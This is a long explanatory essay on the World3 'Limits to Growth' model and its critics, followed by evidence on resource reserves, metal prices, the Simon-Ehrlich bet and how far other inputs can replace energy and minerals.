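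Every unit of industrial output uses up part of a fixed stock of resources. As the stock shrinks, mining takes a larger share of the world's capital and leaves less for new factories, until investment no longer covers wear and tear. Industry then shrinks, and so do farming and health care, which depend on it for fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Industry and farming also release pollution, which harms health and crops. Farmland is limited too, and each further rise in yields costs more than the last.

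Limits need not cause a collapse. A population's growth can slow smoothly as it nears the largest size its surroundings can support. The population overshoots that size if the pressure to slow down comes too late, and it may then collapse if it has damaged its surroundings, as deer herds do after overgrazing their range. World3 contains many such delays. Babies take about 15 years to grow old enough to have children, and some carcinogens take up to 20 years to cause illness. In a separate calculation, Meadows and colleagues supposed that the world began phasing out the insecticide DDT in 1970 and stopped using it by 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995.

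Delays do more harm when growth is fast. Suppose people start to cut back on a pollutant 20 years after emissions pass the safe level, because the harm takes that long to appear. If emissions grow by 3% a year, they will be 81% above the safe level by then, compared with 10% if they grow by 0.5% a year. Meadows and colleagues compare the world to a blindfolded driver who follows a passenger's directions and can stay safe only by slowing down.

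### What happened in the runs

The standard run assumes that people keep behaving as they had since 1900 and that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Industry grows until it runs short of resources, then collapses. The 1972 book omitted the scales from its graphs, but EncycloReader, which reproduces Wikipedia's article on the model, gives figures from the team's later technical report. Industrial output and food per person peak in 2015, population peaks at 7 billion in 2030, and pollution peaks in 2035 at 11 times its 1970 level.

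The team then added technologies one by one. In the table, each run from the second to the sixth keeps the changes from the runs above it.

| Run | Change | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Shortage of resources |
| Doubled resources | Twice the stock in 1970 | Pollution |
| Recycling | New resources per unit of industrial output cut to a quarter in 1975 | Pollution |
| Pollution control | Pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter in 1975 | Shortage of food |
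| Higher yields | Yields per hectare doubled in 1975 | Pollution |
| Birth control | Parents have only the children they want from 1975 | Shortages of food and resources, and pollution, all before 2100 |
| Stabilised | Resource-saving and pollution-reducing technology, and a deliberate halt to growth in population and capital | A deliberate choice, with no collapse by 2100 |

Doubling the resources achieves little because use keeps growing. If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate r, Meadows and colleagues calculate that it will last

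ln(r × s + 1)/r years.

If use grows by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts 60 years, and a 500-year supply lasts 76. The book gives the example of chromium, whose known reserves would have lasted 420 years at a constant rate of use but only 95 years with use growing by 2.6% a year. Five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years at that growth rate.

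Similarly, the other technologies fail because each improvement happens only once. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, total pollution returns to its original level after about 35 years of industrial growth at 4% a year. In the run with higher yields, industrial output soon quadruples, and pollution stops growth again.

In the stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975 and investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990. People buy more services and fewer goods, put more capital into food and soil, and make equipment last longer. Population settles slightly above its 1970 level. Average income is about $1,800 a person, three times the world average at the time, and people have more than twice as much food. If only population growth stops, industry keeps growing until resources run short. In a less strict version of the run, if the policies are delayed from 1975 to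 2000, the world uses about as many resources in those 25 years as it would have used by 2100 if they had started in 1975.

Even the stabilised world slowly uses up its resources, because people in the model always need some minimum amount each year. In the growth models of 1974, that amount could shrink towards zero. Meadows and colleagues accept that no level of population or capital could last forever, though they think the end would be very far away. World3 therefore cannot show that ending growth would make an economy permanent, or that growth could continue.

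### Goods without prices

World3 does not include GDP or prices. It expresses industrial output in dollars, but these dollars stand for a volume of goods, and specialists have disagreed about what they measure. In 1992 three members of the team published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, which proposed a stable world with industrial output of $350 a person, which it said was about South Korea's level. Nordhaus objected that South Korea's GDP was $7,190 a person. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 meant consumer goods at 1968 prices. By Nordhaus's conversion, that was a total income of about $1,900 a person in 1990, still less than half the world average. With so little agreement about the unit, it would be a mistake to read the model's curves as forecasts of GDP.

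World3's treatment of services matters more. As Nordhaus reads the equations, each part of the economy produces a fixed amount of output per unit of capital. A hospital of a given size therefore provides the same amount of health care in 2050 as in 1970, whatever doctors have learned in between. People can raise value per unit of throughput (v) by buying more services and fewer goods, as they do in the stabilised run. Resource use per person also levels off at high incomes, on a curve based on American consumption. But better services cannot raise v, because the equations do not include improvements in services.

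In the team's stable world, only population and capital have to stay constant. Education, art, music, research and sport could "continue to grow indefinitely", and technical progress would let the same capital provide more services. That would be a rise in v, which the book allows for but the model leaves out. A collapse like the one in the standard run would still bring down GDP, because hungry people would have little to spend on services such as music. World3 thus describes a danger to GDP but does not show that GDP has a ceiling.

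Later simulations of this kind have included money. *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption During an Economic Growth Cycle* (King, 2021) models prices, wages and debts alongside a single renewable resource, such as a forest. As the simulated economy nears its limit, GDP grows faster than resource use, a pattern called relative decoupling. King therefore regards this pattern as a result of physical limits, and doubts that it shows people avoiding them. This is a good reason not to treat relative decoupling as proof that growth can continue. But each unit of goods in King's model requires a fixed amount of the resource, so the model again assumes a limit on output per unit of resource.

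### Data, technology and prices

In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus complained that none of the 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships in Forrester's earlier model came "from actual data or empirical studies". In an interview with Oltmans, he added that population in the model grew faster as people became richer, whereas nearly every study had found the opposite. He also objected that technology in the model stood still, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5–3% a year for a century, and that people did nothing about approaching shortages, like "dumb lemmings". When Nordhaus changed a simplified version of the model so that population stopped growing or fell slightly, people became richer than ever before.

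Forrester answered the point about population in 1974, and the chemist Ugo Bardi, who takes his side, describes the reply in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Forrester said that Nordhaus had taken one equation, held its other variables constant, and compared it with data in which everything had changed at once. When Forrester ran the whole model, the relation between birth rates and income roughly matched the historical data. Forrester seems to have been right on this point. Nordhaus's objection is even weaker against World3, where rising industrial output makes people want fewer children after a delay of up to a generation or two. Bardi also argues that Forrester and the Meadows team had used historical data to set their models' constants. By 1992 Nordhaus accepted that the Meadows team had made some attempt at this, but still complained that they had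 not estimated the equations statistically.

His objection about technology has held up better. A group at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit pursued it in *Thinking About the Future* (1973), later reprinted as *Models of Doom*. This was the unit's first book, according to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025). The group reran the models with technology that improved a little every year and found that fast enough improvement could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

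Suppose output grows by 3% a year for a century, to about 19 times its original level, and total pollution starts at 1.

| Pollution per unit of output | Total pollution after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Falls once, to a quarter | 4.8 |
| Falls by 1% a year | 7.0 |
| Falls by 3% a year | 0.9 |

Slow improvement does worse over the century than the single large cut. Improvement that keeps pace with growth holds pollution roughly constant for as long as people can sustain it. The Sussex result therefore shows that the collapse in World3 depends on technology falling behind, not that technology will prevent a collapse. The World3 team had assumed that technology would fall behind when they allowed each improvement only once.

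Meadows and colleagues made their assumption because cleaning up gets more expensive as it gets more thorough. At one sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would have cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. This is evidence that a given technique has limits, but it is much weaker evidence about technology as a whole, because engineers can change the process so that it produces less waste. Nordhaus added in 1992 that doubling resources or yields in the model runs did not address the problem, since a larger stock does not help an economy escape a limit that only continuing progress could raise.

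Robert Solow's complaint was about prices. Spodek, in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read*, reprints long passages from Solow's essay *Is the End of the World at Hand?* (1973). Solow argued that the collapse was closer to an assumption than a conclusion. If an economy uses up a finite stock at an increasing rate, and nothing makes it slow down as the stock runs low, then it must crash, and "you hardly need a giant computer" to find that out. In a real economy, scarcity raises prices, and higher prices lead people to use less and look for substitutes. Gordon, writing in 1976, likewise faulted the team for neglecting prices, and also called their data on resources seriously wrong. (How prices and reserves have actually moved since 1972 is a matter for the historical record.)

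The team did include prices in a separate model of chromium, where rising prices led buyers to use less and switch to other metals. Use declined gradually instead of crashing, and chromium lasted 125 years before it became too expensive to mine, compared with 95 years under unchecked growth. Doubling the reserves added only 20 years.

Prices therefore weaken the case for overshoot more than the case for a limit. If mine owners behave as Hotelling's rule assumes, the price rises long before the ore runs out, which removes much of the delay that causes overshoot in World3. But pollution has no such owner, as Solow recognised. Factories and drivers pollute without paying for the damage, so he proposed taxing or regulating what they release. He cited an estimate that a vigorous clean-up of the United States would cost about 2% of national output by 2000, or half of one year's growth. The team's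 argument about delays is strongest for pollutants that do lasting harm before anyone notices, because governments cannot tax or regulate a pollutant for harm they don't yet know about.

### Were the runs forecasts?

Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They were looking for a general pattern, just as anyone can tell that a ball thrown upwards will come down without knowing exactly when. They believed this pattern depended mainly on the structure of the feedback loops and would hold despite large errors in the numbers. They also said that each run was valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would change their behaviour once a collapse began. It is therefore unfair to treat the part of each curve after that point as a prediction.

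But the book also says that, without major changes to the present system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a conditional forecast, and "certainly" is far stronger than the team's disclaimers allow. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the research organisation RAND, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated their case. Hayes (2012) worked through World3's 150 or so equations and became no more confident in its predictions.

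In 1992 Nordhaus used a small model to challenge the claim that a model's numerical assumptions hardly matter. His model has no capital, pollution or resources. Output depends on the number of workers, with diminishing returns, and richer parents have more children, who become the next generation of workers. With one set of numbers, output per person settles into a regular cycle. With slightly higher numbers, it fluctuates chaotically and unpredictably. A third version grows steadily, but only because Nordhaus removed the diminishing returns, which impose the limit. The example shows that the numbers can change the pattern of output as well as its timing. But output stays within limits in both the regular and the chaotic version, so the example casts more doubt on predictions of how growth will end than on the prediction that it will end.

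### Comparisons with later data

Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared the runs with data for 1970–2000 and found that the standard run fitted well. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, describes a comparison with newer data on population, fertility, mortality, pollution, industrial output, food, and health and education services, among other things. It covered four runs:

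- business as usual, with no changes
- business as usual with twice the resources
- twice the resources, plus exceptionally fast development and adoption of technology
- a stabilised world, with the same technology and a change in people's values.

The two runs in the middle came closest to the data. Business as usual had fitted best in earlier comparisons, and Herrington still found it a good fit, according to a column in Resilience. The stabilised world fitted worst, but the differences between the runs were often small.

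The two closest runs fit the data about equally well. In both, growth in food and industrial output stops by about 2030 and a decline follows. Pollution causes a collapse in one run. In the other, which assumes fast technical progress, the rising cost of technology eventually causes a decline but no collapse. This second run supports the Sussex group's point, since much faster technical progress prevents a collapse in the modellers' own simulation.

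Data from years of growth are little help in distinguishing model runs that differ mainly in how growth ends. For example, two worlds could start in 1970 with enough resources to last 250 and 500 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year in both, each will be using about five times as much by 2010. The first will have used up about 40% of its stock and the second about 20%, but their records of yearly use will be identical, and a world with unlimited resources would produce the same record. A good fit during those 40 years would therefore support the model's account of growth but provide almost no evidence about the limit. To learn more, researchers would have to measure the remaining stock directly or look for early signs of strain, such as mining taking a growing share of capital.

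Some of the dates can already be checked. In the main run of the 1992 version, which Nordhaus describes, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, but it actually rose. The run also has world population peaking at 7 billion in 2030, but it passed 8 billion in 2022. The team had warned readers not to rely on exact dates and levels, so these errors do not refute the general pattern. But if the dates do not count and the pattern appears only once growth has ended, continued growth can never prove the model wrong.

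Recalibration has the same weakness. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit more recent data. Their version still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. New data can move the peaks, but the recalibration kept the equations that produce them.

The next 10 or 15 years will be a better test, because the runs diverge much more sharply after 2020. If industrial output and food per person fell worldwide while pollution damage rose, the run with doubled resources would be much more credible. Even then, researchers would need to rule out war, falling demand and bad policy as causes, and growth might still resume with better technology. If output keeps rising past 2040, these runs will have failed, but that would not show that growth can continue forever, because a larger resource stock or slower pollution damage could put the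 same collapse later in the century.

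## Resource prices and reserves over time

If the world were running short of metals and fuels, their prices should rise relative to other goods long before total output fell, because each tonne would take more labour and equipment to extract and buyers would compete for the supply. Economists look for this rise in the *real price*, which is the price divided by the general price level. If copper goes from $4 to $8 a pound while all other prices also double, its real price has not changed. When a resource's real price falls, economists usually conclude that it has become less scarce, because people give up less of other goods to get another tonne.

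A high price also gives people reasons to do things that lower it. According to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*, the economist Julian Simon, the best-known optimist about resources, listed four such responses: people use less, search for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. Simon expected these responses to leave the price lower than it had been before the shortage. Copper already has many substitutes. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists aluminium for power cables and car radiators, optical fibre for telecommunications and plastic for water pipes.

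### Reserves and the metal in the ground

Many forecasts of shortage divide a resource's reserves by its yearly use. The US Geological Survey (USGS) defines *reserves* as the part of a known deposit that companies could extract profitably at the time of the estimate. *Resources* include reserves, known deposits that may become profitable to extract only in the future, and undiscovered deposits that geologists expect to exist. The Earth's crust as a whole contains far more, mostly at low concentrations in ordinary rock. The table combines USGS figures for copper with an estimate of the copper in the whole crust from *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2015).

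| Copper | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Reserves in 1970 | 280 |
| Mined worldwide since 1970 | 712 |
| Reserves in 2024 | 980 |
| Resources, as estimated in 1970 | 1,600 |
| Resources still in the ground, as estimated for 2015 | 5,000 |
| Whole crust | 1,510,000,000 |

Since 1970, companies have mined two and a half times that year's copper reserves, yet reserves have grown to three and a half times their 1970 level. New discoveries, better techniques and changes in price must therefore have added about 1,400 million tonnes, or five times the original reserves. USGS compares reserves to a working inventory. Drilling is expensive, so a company has little reason to prove the existence of ore it won't mine for 50 years. At the 2025 mining rate of 23 million tonnes a year, copper reserves would last about 43 years, but that figure depends on how far ahead companies plan as well as on how much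 copper there is.

Forecasters have often treated known reserves as all that could ever be extracted. The newsletter Roots of Progress quotes the geologist Ira Joralemon, who warned in 1924 that the world's copper would last "hardly a score of years". In 1909 the USGS predicted that American oil production would end by about 1935, and it repeated the prediction for almost 20 years, but production reached a record 4.8 billion barrels in 2024.

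The total in the crust can mislead in the opposite direction. At today's rate of mining, the crust's copper would last about 66 million years. But if use grew by 2% a year, the formula that Meadows and colleagues applied to chromium gives only about 700 years, even if miners could process the entire crust. Schwerhoff and Stuermer give a figure of 483 years, which matches growth of about 3%. They call such periods "close enough to infinity for all practical economic purposes". That is reasonable for planning a mine, but it implies that copper use cannot grow at a steady rate forever.

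### Extraction costs and the wager

Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse published the first major study of long-run scarcity, *Scarcity and Growth*, in 1963. They reasoned that if resources were becoming scarcer, extracting each unit would take more labour and capital. In American data from the late nineteenth century to 1957, they found no such increase except in forestry. They attributed this to technology improving faster than the quality of deposits declined.

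*The Scarcity of Resource Economics* (Norgaard, 1986) argues that economists had accepted this result too readily. Studies of this kind counted the workers a firm hired and the equipment it owned, but not the labour and capital used to produce the fuel, fertiliser and services it bought. Suppose a farm once needed ten workers for a given harvest, and now needs five, plus fertiliser and fuel that take four workers to produce elsewhere. The measured labour has halved, but the total labour has fallen by only a tenth. The studies also left out the cost of developing the new technology.

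Norgaard added that costs can fall without better technology if companies don't find the best deposits first. In the United States, oil companies had kept discovering fields that yielded more per well than the old ones, which made oil cheaper. But a run of good discoveries is a weaker reason than steady improvement in methods to expect cheap oil in the future.

In 1980 Simon made a bet about prices with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had predicted that population growth would cause severe shortages. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. Simon would pay the difference if the real price of the metals rose, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the price fell.

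By 1990 the world had about 20% more people. According to an essay by Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley in Cato Unbound, the metals then cost $1,003.93, almost exactly what they had cost in 1980. If their price had kept up with inflation, they would have cost about $1,580, so their real price had fallen by about 36%. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07.

The decade of the bet favored Simon. In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of all ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008, and 59.5% of the 25-year periods. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, likewise concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his mix of metals carefully.

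In a study republished by Human Progress, Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and measured metal prices against the wages of American blue-collar workers instead of against consumer prices. By this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the time. The metals' dollar prices were about 30 times as high in 2019 as in 1900, but wages were about 236 times as high, so an hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal. This is a good measure of what workers can afford but weak evidence about metals, because when wages rise faster than prices in general, an hour's work buys more of anything whose price only keeps up with inflation.

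These percentages are also less precise than they sound. Ten-year periods that start one year apart share nine years of data, so a century of prices contains only about ten separate tests. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) compared each metal's prices at the start and end of each decade and found a roughly even split between Simon and Ehrlich. It also found that real prices were close to their 1900 levels, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This long-run record is better evidence for Simon than the result of the bet, because Ehrlich's argument implied that prices would rise over the long run as demand grew.

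### Trends over a century or more

Studies of more goods over longer periods disagree about whether real prices have risen slightly or not at all. Schwerhoff and Stuermer collected prices for 65 non-renewable resources from 1700 to 2018. Giving each resource equal weight, they found that prices were stable overall, although oil and gas have become more expensive since the 1970s. In an earlier study quoted by Our World in Data, Stuermer described mineral prices since 1840 as "basically trend-less".

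The economist David Jacks finds a modest rise in real commodity prices. His latest update, in *From boom to bust*, covers 42 commodities up to 2023, including farm products as well as minerals, and weights each by the value of its production in 1975. An earlier version, reported in *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*, used 2011 values and found a much larger rise.

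| Starting year | Rise in real prices to 2023, 1975 weights | Rise in the earlier version, 2011 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | 252% |
| 1950 | 47% | 192% |
| 1975 | 16% | 46% |

Part of the gap may come from the end dates, since the earlier version stopped during a commodity boom, but the weights matter too, because those from a late year give more weight to goods that have become more expensive. Suppose two goods start with equal sales, and one then doubles in price while the other halves, with quantities unchanged. Weighted by sales at the start, prices have risen by 25% on average. Weighted by sales at the end, 80% of which come from the expensive good, they have risen by 70%.

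If official indexes overstate inflation, as Nordhaus's history of lighting suggests, then adjusting commodity prices with them understates any real rise. An overstatement of 0.5% a year would make a price that had really risen by 82% over 120 years look flat. A finding of "no significant trend" is therefore compatible with a slow rise, especially because commodity prices fluctuate so much. Jacks finds cycles lasting decades, with shorter booms and busts inside them.

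Even so, none of these series looks like that of a resource nearing exhaustion. Under Hotelling's rule, a resource's net price would rise about 130-fold in a century at an interest rate of 5%. Falling extraction costs could offset some of that increase in the market price at first, but not indefinitely. A rise of 41% since 1900, or even 252% (about 3.5-fold), is far smaller.

A single year's prices say little about long-run trends. Flanagan estimates that copper in New York averaged a record $4.80 a pound in 2025 (not adjusted for inflation), 14% more than in 2024. Analysts attributed the increase mainly to uncertainty about American tariffs. Copper averaged about $4.40 a pound in London, and world mine production was the same as in 2024.

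### How poorer ore can yield metal at the same price

Miners generally take the richest ore first. According to Roots of Progress, copper ore contained 12% copper or more in the eighteenth century and less than 1% by the end of the twentieth. Producing a tonne of copper now takes about 16 times as much rock as in 1900, yet the price has stayed mostly flat because extraction has become about 16 times as efficient.

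Schwerhoff and Stuermer offer an explanation of why these two changes might keep offsetting each other. Their model starts from a pattern in geochemistry in which poorer deposits contain more metal in total, because there is so much more low-grade rock. They approximate it by making the quantity of metal at each grade proportional to 1 divided by the grade. (The grade is the share of metal in the rock.) The total quantity in all deposits down to some lowest workable grade is then

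total metal = δ × ln(1/lowest grade),

where δ is larger for more abundant metals. Technology lowers that grade, but with diminishing returns, because each new step reduces it by the same proportion instead of the same number of percentage points. The table assumes that each step halves the grade and that δ is 100.

| Steps in technology | Lowest workable grade | Total metal made available |
|---|---|---|
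| 1 | 50% | 69 |
| 2 | 25% | 139 |
| 7 | 0.78% | 485 |
| 8 | 0.39% | 555 |

The first step lowers the grade by 50 percentage points and the eighth by only 0.39, yet each makes another 69 units of metal available. If every step also costs the same to invent and put into practice, the cost per unit of metal never changes. In a competitive market,

price = (cost of inventing a step + cost of its machine)/metal made available by the step.

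In this model, a growing economy demands more metal, and mining companies pay for more advances in extraction technology each year. Each machine suits only one grade of ore and becomes useless once that ore is gone, so research into extraction has to grow along with the economy. As a result, metal use grows while the price stays constant. Depletion does not slow economic growth, whereas it always does in the models that Stiglitz and Nordhaus used.

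This is a plausible account of the past two centuries, but its formulas are a poor guide to the distant future. They imply an unlimited amount of metal as the grade approaches zero, although Schwerhoff and Stuermer recognise that the amount is finite. They also imply that the lowest grade falls extremely fast. Each time the total ever mined doubles, the formula squares the grade, so 1% becomes 0.01% and then 0.000001%. If extraction grows by 2% a year, these two doublings would take only about 70 years. The grade would then be lower than copper's share of ordinary rock, and so past the point where poorer ore exists in growing amounts.

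Geology may also become a constraint earlier. Some geologists think there is a "mineralogical barrier", a grade below which most of the metal is scattered through the crystals of other minerals instead of forming its own, making it much harder to extract. A study of copper deposits by Michael Gerst could neither confirm nor refute this. In Schwerhoff and Stuermer's model, if technology stopped keeping up with geology for this or any other reason, the price of the resource would rise over time, the economy would use less of it for each unit of output, and growth would slow. The model shows how constant prices are possible, but estimating how long they will last requires evidence about mineral deposits and the progress of research.

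### What owners know

Norgaard has a more fundamental objection to using prices as evidence. A price can indicate scarcity only if resource owners know how scarce their resources are and act on that knowledge. If they do know, economists could ask them. If they don't, the price reflects their mistake. Suppose the owners of an oilfield believe it will last 500 years, when it will last 50. They will sell cheaply, and the low price will look like evidence of abundance until somebody discovers the error.

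The argument is correct about prices taken alone, but other evidence can avoid the circularity. Norgaard recommended combining economic data with direct observation of the resources. Copper ore grades fell while the metal's price stayed roughly flat, so the industry must have found cheaper ways to handle poor ore, whatever mine owners believed about the future. Failed forecasts are also relevant, since owners who kept selling copper after 1924 were better informed, or luckier, than the geologist who expected it to run out.

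He also objected to the way economists use substitution. In his view, if aluminium can replace copper in cables, that shows only that economists should have studied the scarcity of all conductors together. This is a fair point about method, but in this case studying them together strengthens the optimists' argument, because Schwerhoff and Stuermer's figures imply that the crust contains about 1,300 times as much aluminium as copper.

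His objection is much stronger for the distant future, because even perfectly informed owners would have almost no reason to charge more today for a shortage centuries away. Suppose everyone knew that copper would cost an extra $1 million a tonne in 200 years. At an interest rate of 5%, that extra $1 million is worth about $58 now. The London price in 2025 was about $9,700 a tonne, so even certain knowledge of a catastrophic shortage would raise it by only 0.6%. Prices therefore carry a good deal of information about the next decade or two but almost none about the centuries that the finite-world argument concerns.

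### Costs that nobody pays

Prices also leave out damage that producers and buyers don't have to pay for. If a tonne of metal sells for $10 and mining it does $3 of damage to a river, its full cost is $13. If better machines cut the price to $9 but poorer ore raises the damage to $6, the full cost rises to $15. Norgaard expected something like this, because low-grade ore requires more energy and produces more waste. Donella Meadows, one of the World3 team, wrote after the bet that falling prices reflected only a "denial of the real social and environmental costs" of extraction.

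Giorgos Kallis, an environmental scientist who argues for limiting growth, replied to Tupy and Pooley in Cato Unbound. He accepts that Simon won and that Ehrlich was wrong about looming shortages, but says "The problem now is not scarcity, but damage". He adds that fossil fuels, which cause climate change, made extraction cheaper. If so, the price of copper has stayed flat partly because miners have not paid for climate damage that everyone else bears. That makes the price a poor measure of how long people can go on mining copper in the same way, though it does not mean that copper is physically scarce.

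Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon another bet. He declined, saying he would rather bet on "measures of actual welfare, rather than intermediate conditions", such as life expectancy and food supply. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes a study that finds Simon would have won on those measures. Welfare is what ultimately matters, and its steady improvement is evidence against the claim that unpriced damage has already cancelled the gains from growth. But damage to soils or the climate can build up for decades before it affects how long people live, so this evidence does not rule out future harm.

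The record is also less reassuring for living resources than for minerals. Forestry was the exception in Barnett and Morse's study. The clearest cases of exhaustion that Roots of Progress identifies are the large animals that people hunted to extinction in prehistoric times and silphium, a plant the Romans prized as a medicine and perfume. People can recycle copper or mine lower-grade ore, but they cannot bring back an extinct species. Metal prices are therefore weak evidence against Dasgupta's warning about ecosystems.

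### From cheap minerals to endless growth

Forecasts that treat today's reserves of metals and fuels as the whole supply have failed repeatedly for more than a century, for reasons that economists understand and that still apply. This record makes a general shortage of minerals unlikely within the next few decades, though a war, a cartel or slow investment in mines could make a particular metal expensive for years.

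The price record cannot show that prices will stay flat forever. Resilience's *A question of scarcity* quotes Herman Daly, who distinguished the relative scarcity of one resource, which substitution can relieve, from the absolute scarcity of resources as a whole, which he thought must increase as the economy grows. Daly is right that a long period of stable prices could precede a rise, but his distinction does not indicate when the rise would come.

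A limit on GDP also depends on value per unit of throughput (v), and price records contain little evidence about v. Schwerhoff and Stuermer estimate that the world extracted 3.3 million tonnes of non-renewable resources in 1700 and 21 billion tonnes in 2018, more than a 6,000-fold increase. World GDP rose about 190-fold, so output per tonne of these resources fell to about a thirtieth of its 1700 level. Part of the fall came from coal replacing wood, which their figures exclude. Fossil fuel use per unit of output has also declined since the middle of the twentieth century. Over the whole period, though, low prices helped the economy grow by making more throughput affordable, and gave people little reason to get more value from each tonne.

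## Estimates of how far other inputs replace resources

Most metals and fuels have been cheap for most of the past century, so the best evidence on substitution comes from the years when one of them became expensive. Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) from how firms respond. In the simplest case, they need only the resource's price and its share of total spending. Suppose energy takes 5% of spending, its price doubles relative to other goods, and technology stays the same.

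| σ | Energy used per unit of output | Energy's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 7.1% |
| 1 | Falls by 50% | 5% |
| 2 | Falls by 75% | 2.5% |

A share that rises and falls with the price is therefore a sign of hard substitution.

How far other inputs can replace a resource depends on how long firms have had to respond. A haulage company can do little about its diesel bill in the month the price doubles. Over ten years it can buy more fuel-efficient lorries, and over thirty years manufacturers can design lorries that don't need diesel.

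### Fossil energy in the United States

In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson found that firms in the United States can hardly replace energy with capital and labour in the short run, but that energy-saving innovation increased sharply after the oil shocks of the 1970s. An earlier version, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), explains their method in detail. Fossil energy's share of American income closely followed the price of fossil energy. The share was about 3% in 1949, drifted down until the first oil shock, jumped, fell from 1981 until the late 1990s and then rose again.

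Nobody observes technology directly, so when firms use less energy after a price rise, it is hard to tell whether they switched to methods they already knew or adopted new ones. Hassler and colleagues assumed that technology improves fairly smoothly, and chose the value of σ that made its estimated path smoothest. Their estimate was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, this estimate means that a 10% rise in the price of energy would make firms use about 0.04% less energy per unit of output that year. A σ of 0.8 would fit the data only if energy-saving technology had improved by more than 50,000% between 1980 and 1998.

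(The estimate leaves out petrol for private cars, partly because drivers respond to its price more readily.)

When σ is close to zero, energy-saving technology is almost the same as real GDP per unit of fossil energy, which is v for this resource. The 2012 estimates therefore show how v responded to the price.

| Period | Price of fossil energy | Growth of energy-saving technology, per year |
|---|---|---|
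| 1949–1973 | Falling | 0.15% |
| 1973–1981 | Rising steeply | 3.69% |
| 1982–1998 | Falling | 1.80% |
| Late 1990s–2009 | Rising | 2.35% |

This is good evidence that v depends on incentives. It barely changed for a generation while energy got cheaper, then rose about 2.4-fold between 1973 and 2009. Some of the rise may not reflect better technology, because an economy that moves into services or imports its steel also needs less energy per dollar. Nuclear power and renewables explain little of the rise, since fossil fuels supplied around 85% of American energy in 2008, compared with 91% in 1949.

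Casey (2018), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, reached a similar result using a different method. Between 1971 and 2014, final energy use per unit of output in the United States fell by roughly 60%. Final energy is the energy users buy, such as electricity and petrol, so more efficient power stations cannot explain the fall. Casey found the same general pattern in Germany and Japan.

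### How research steadies energy's share

Inventors work on saving whichever input is expensive, a pattern called *directed technical change*. This is why replacing resources with other inputs can be nearly impossible today but fairly easy over several decades.

Suppose energy takes 5% of a firm's costs, and capital and labour take the other 95%. Research that cuts energy use by 1% saves 0.05% of costs, while research that cuts the use of capital and labour by 1% saves 0.95%. Energy research is worthwhile only if progress there is at least 19 times as easy. If energy becomes more expensive and its share rises to 20%, the savings become 0.2% and 0.8%, and energy research is worthwhile when progress is only four times as easy. More researchers then work on energy, firms need less of it for each unit of output, and its share of costs falls again, even if no machines replace energy in the meantime.

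The share settles where the gains from the two kinds of research balance. If giving up one percentage point of growth in the productivity of capital and labour buys x points of energy saving, then

energy's long-run share = 1/(1 + x).

Estimates of x are much less certain than the estimate of short-run σ. In 2012, Hassler and colleagues put x at 1.23, because energy-saving technology had improved fastest when other productivity growth was slow. That value implied that energy's long-run share would be 45% and that consumption would grow by only 1.07% a year. The later working paper *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* put fossil energy's long-run share at just under 10%, which would require x to be above 9. Without innovation that responds to scarcity, the share would eventually reach 100%.

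The wide gap between these results is unsurprising, since both rest largely on one country's response to the oil shocks. Slow productivity growth in the 1970s could have had causes other than a shift in research. But Hassler and colleagues cite some independent support for such a shift from David Popp, who found that spending on energy research and on other research tended to move in opposite directions.

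The same team applied the later estimates to the world economy in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021). With σ at 0.02 and a finite stock of oil as the only energy source, the estimates imply long-run growth of about 1.9% a year. Energy use falls by 1.5% a year, while output per unit of energy rises by about 3.4%.

| Years on this path | Energy use | Output | Output per unit of energy (v) |
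|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 6.3 | 29 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 10,000 | 20 million |

To meet this requirement, v must rise faster than the 2.44% a year that the United States averaged from 1973 to 2009, and must do so forever. The model allows this because it assumes that a given number of researchers always raises energy efficiency by the same percentage, however high it already is. Endless growth is therefore partly an assumption of the model. In 2012, Hassler and colleagues themselves called it a "leap of faith" to use past returns to research as a guide to the future.

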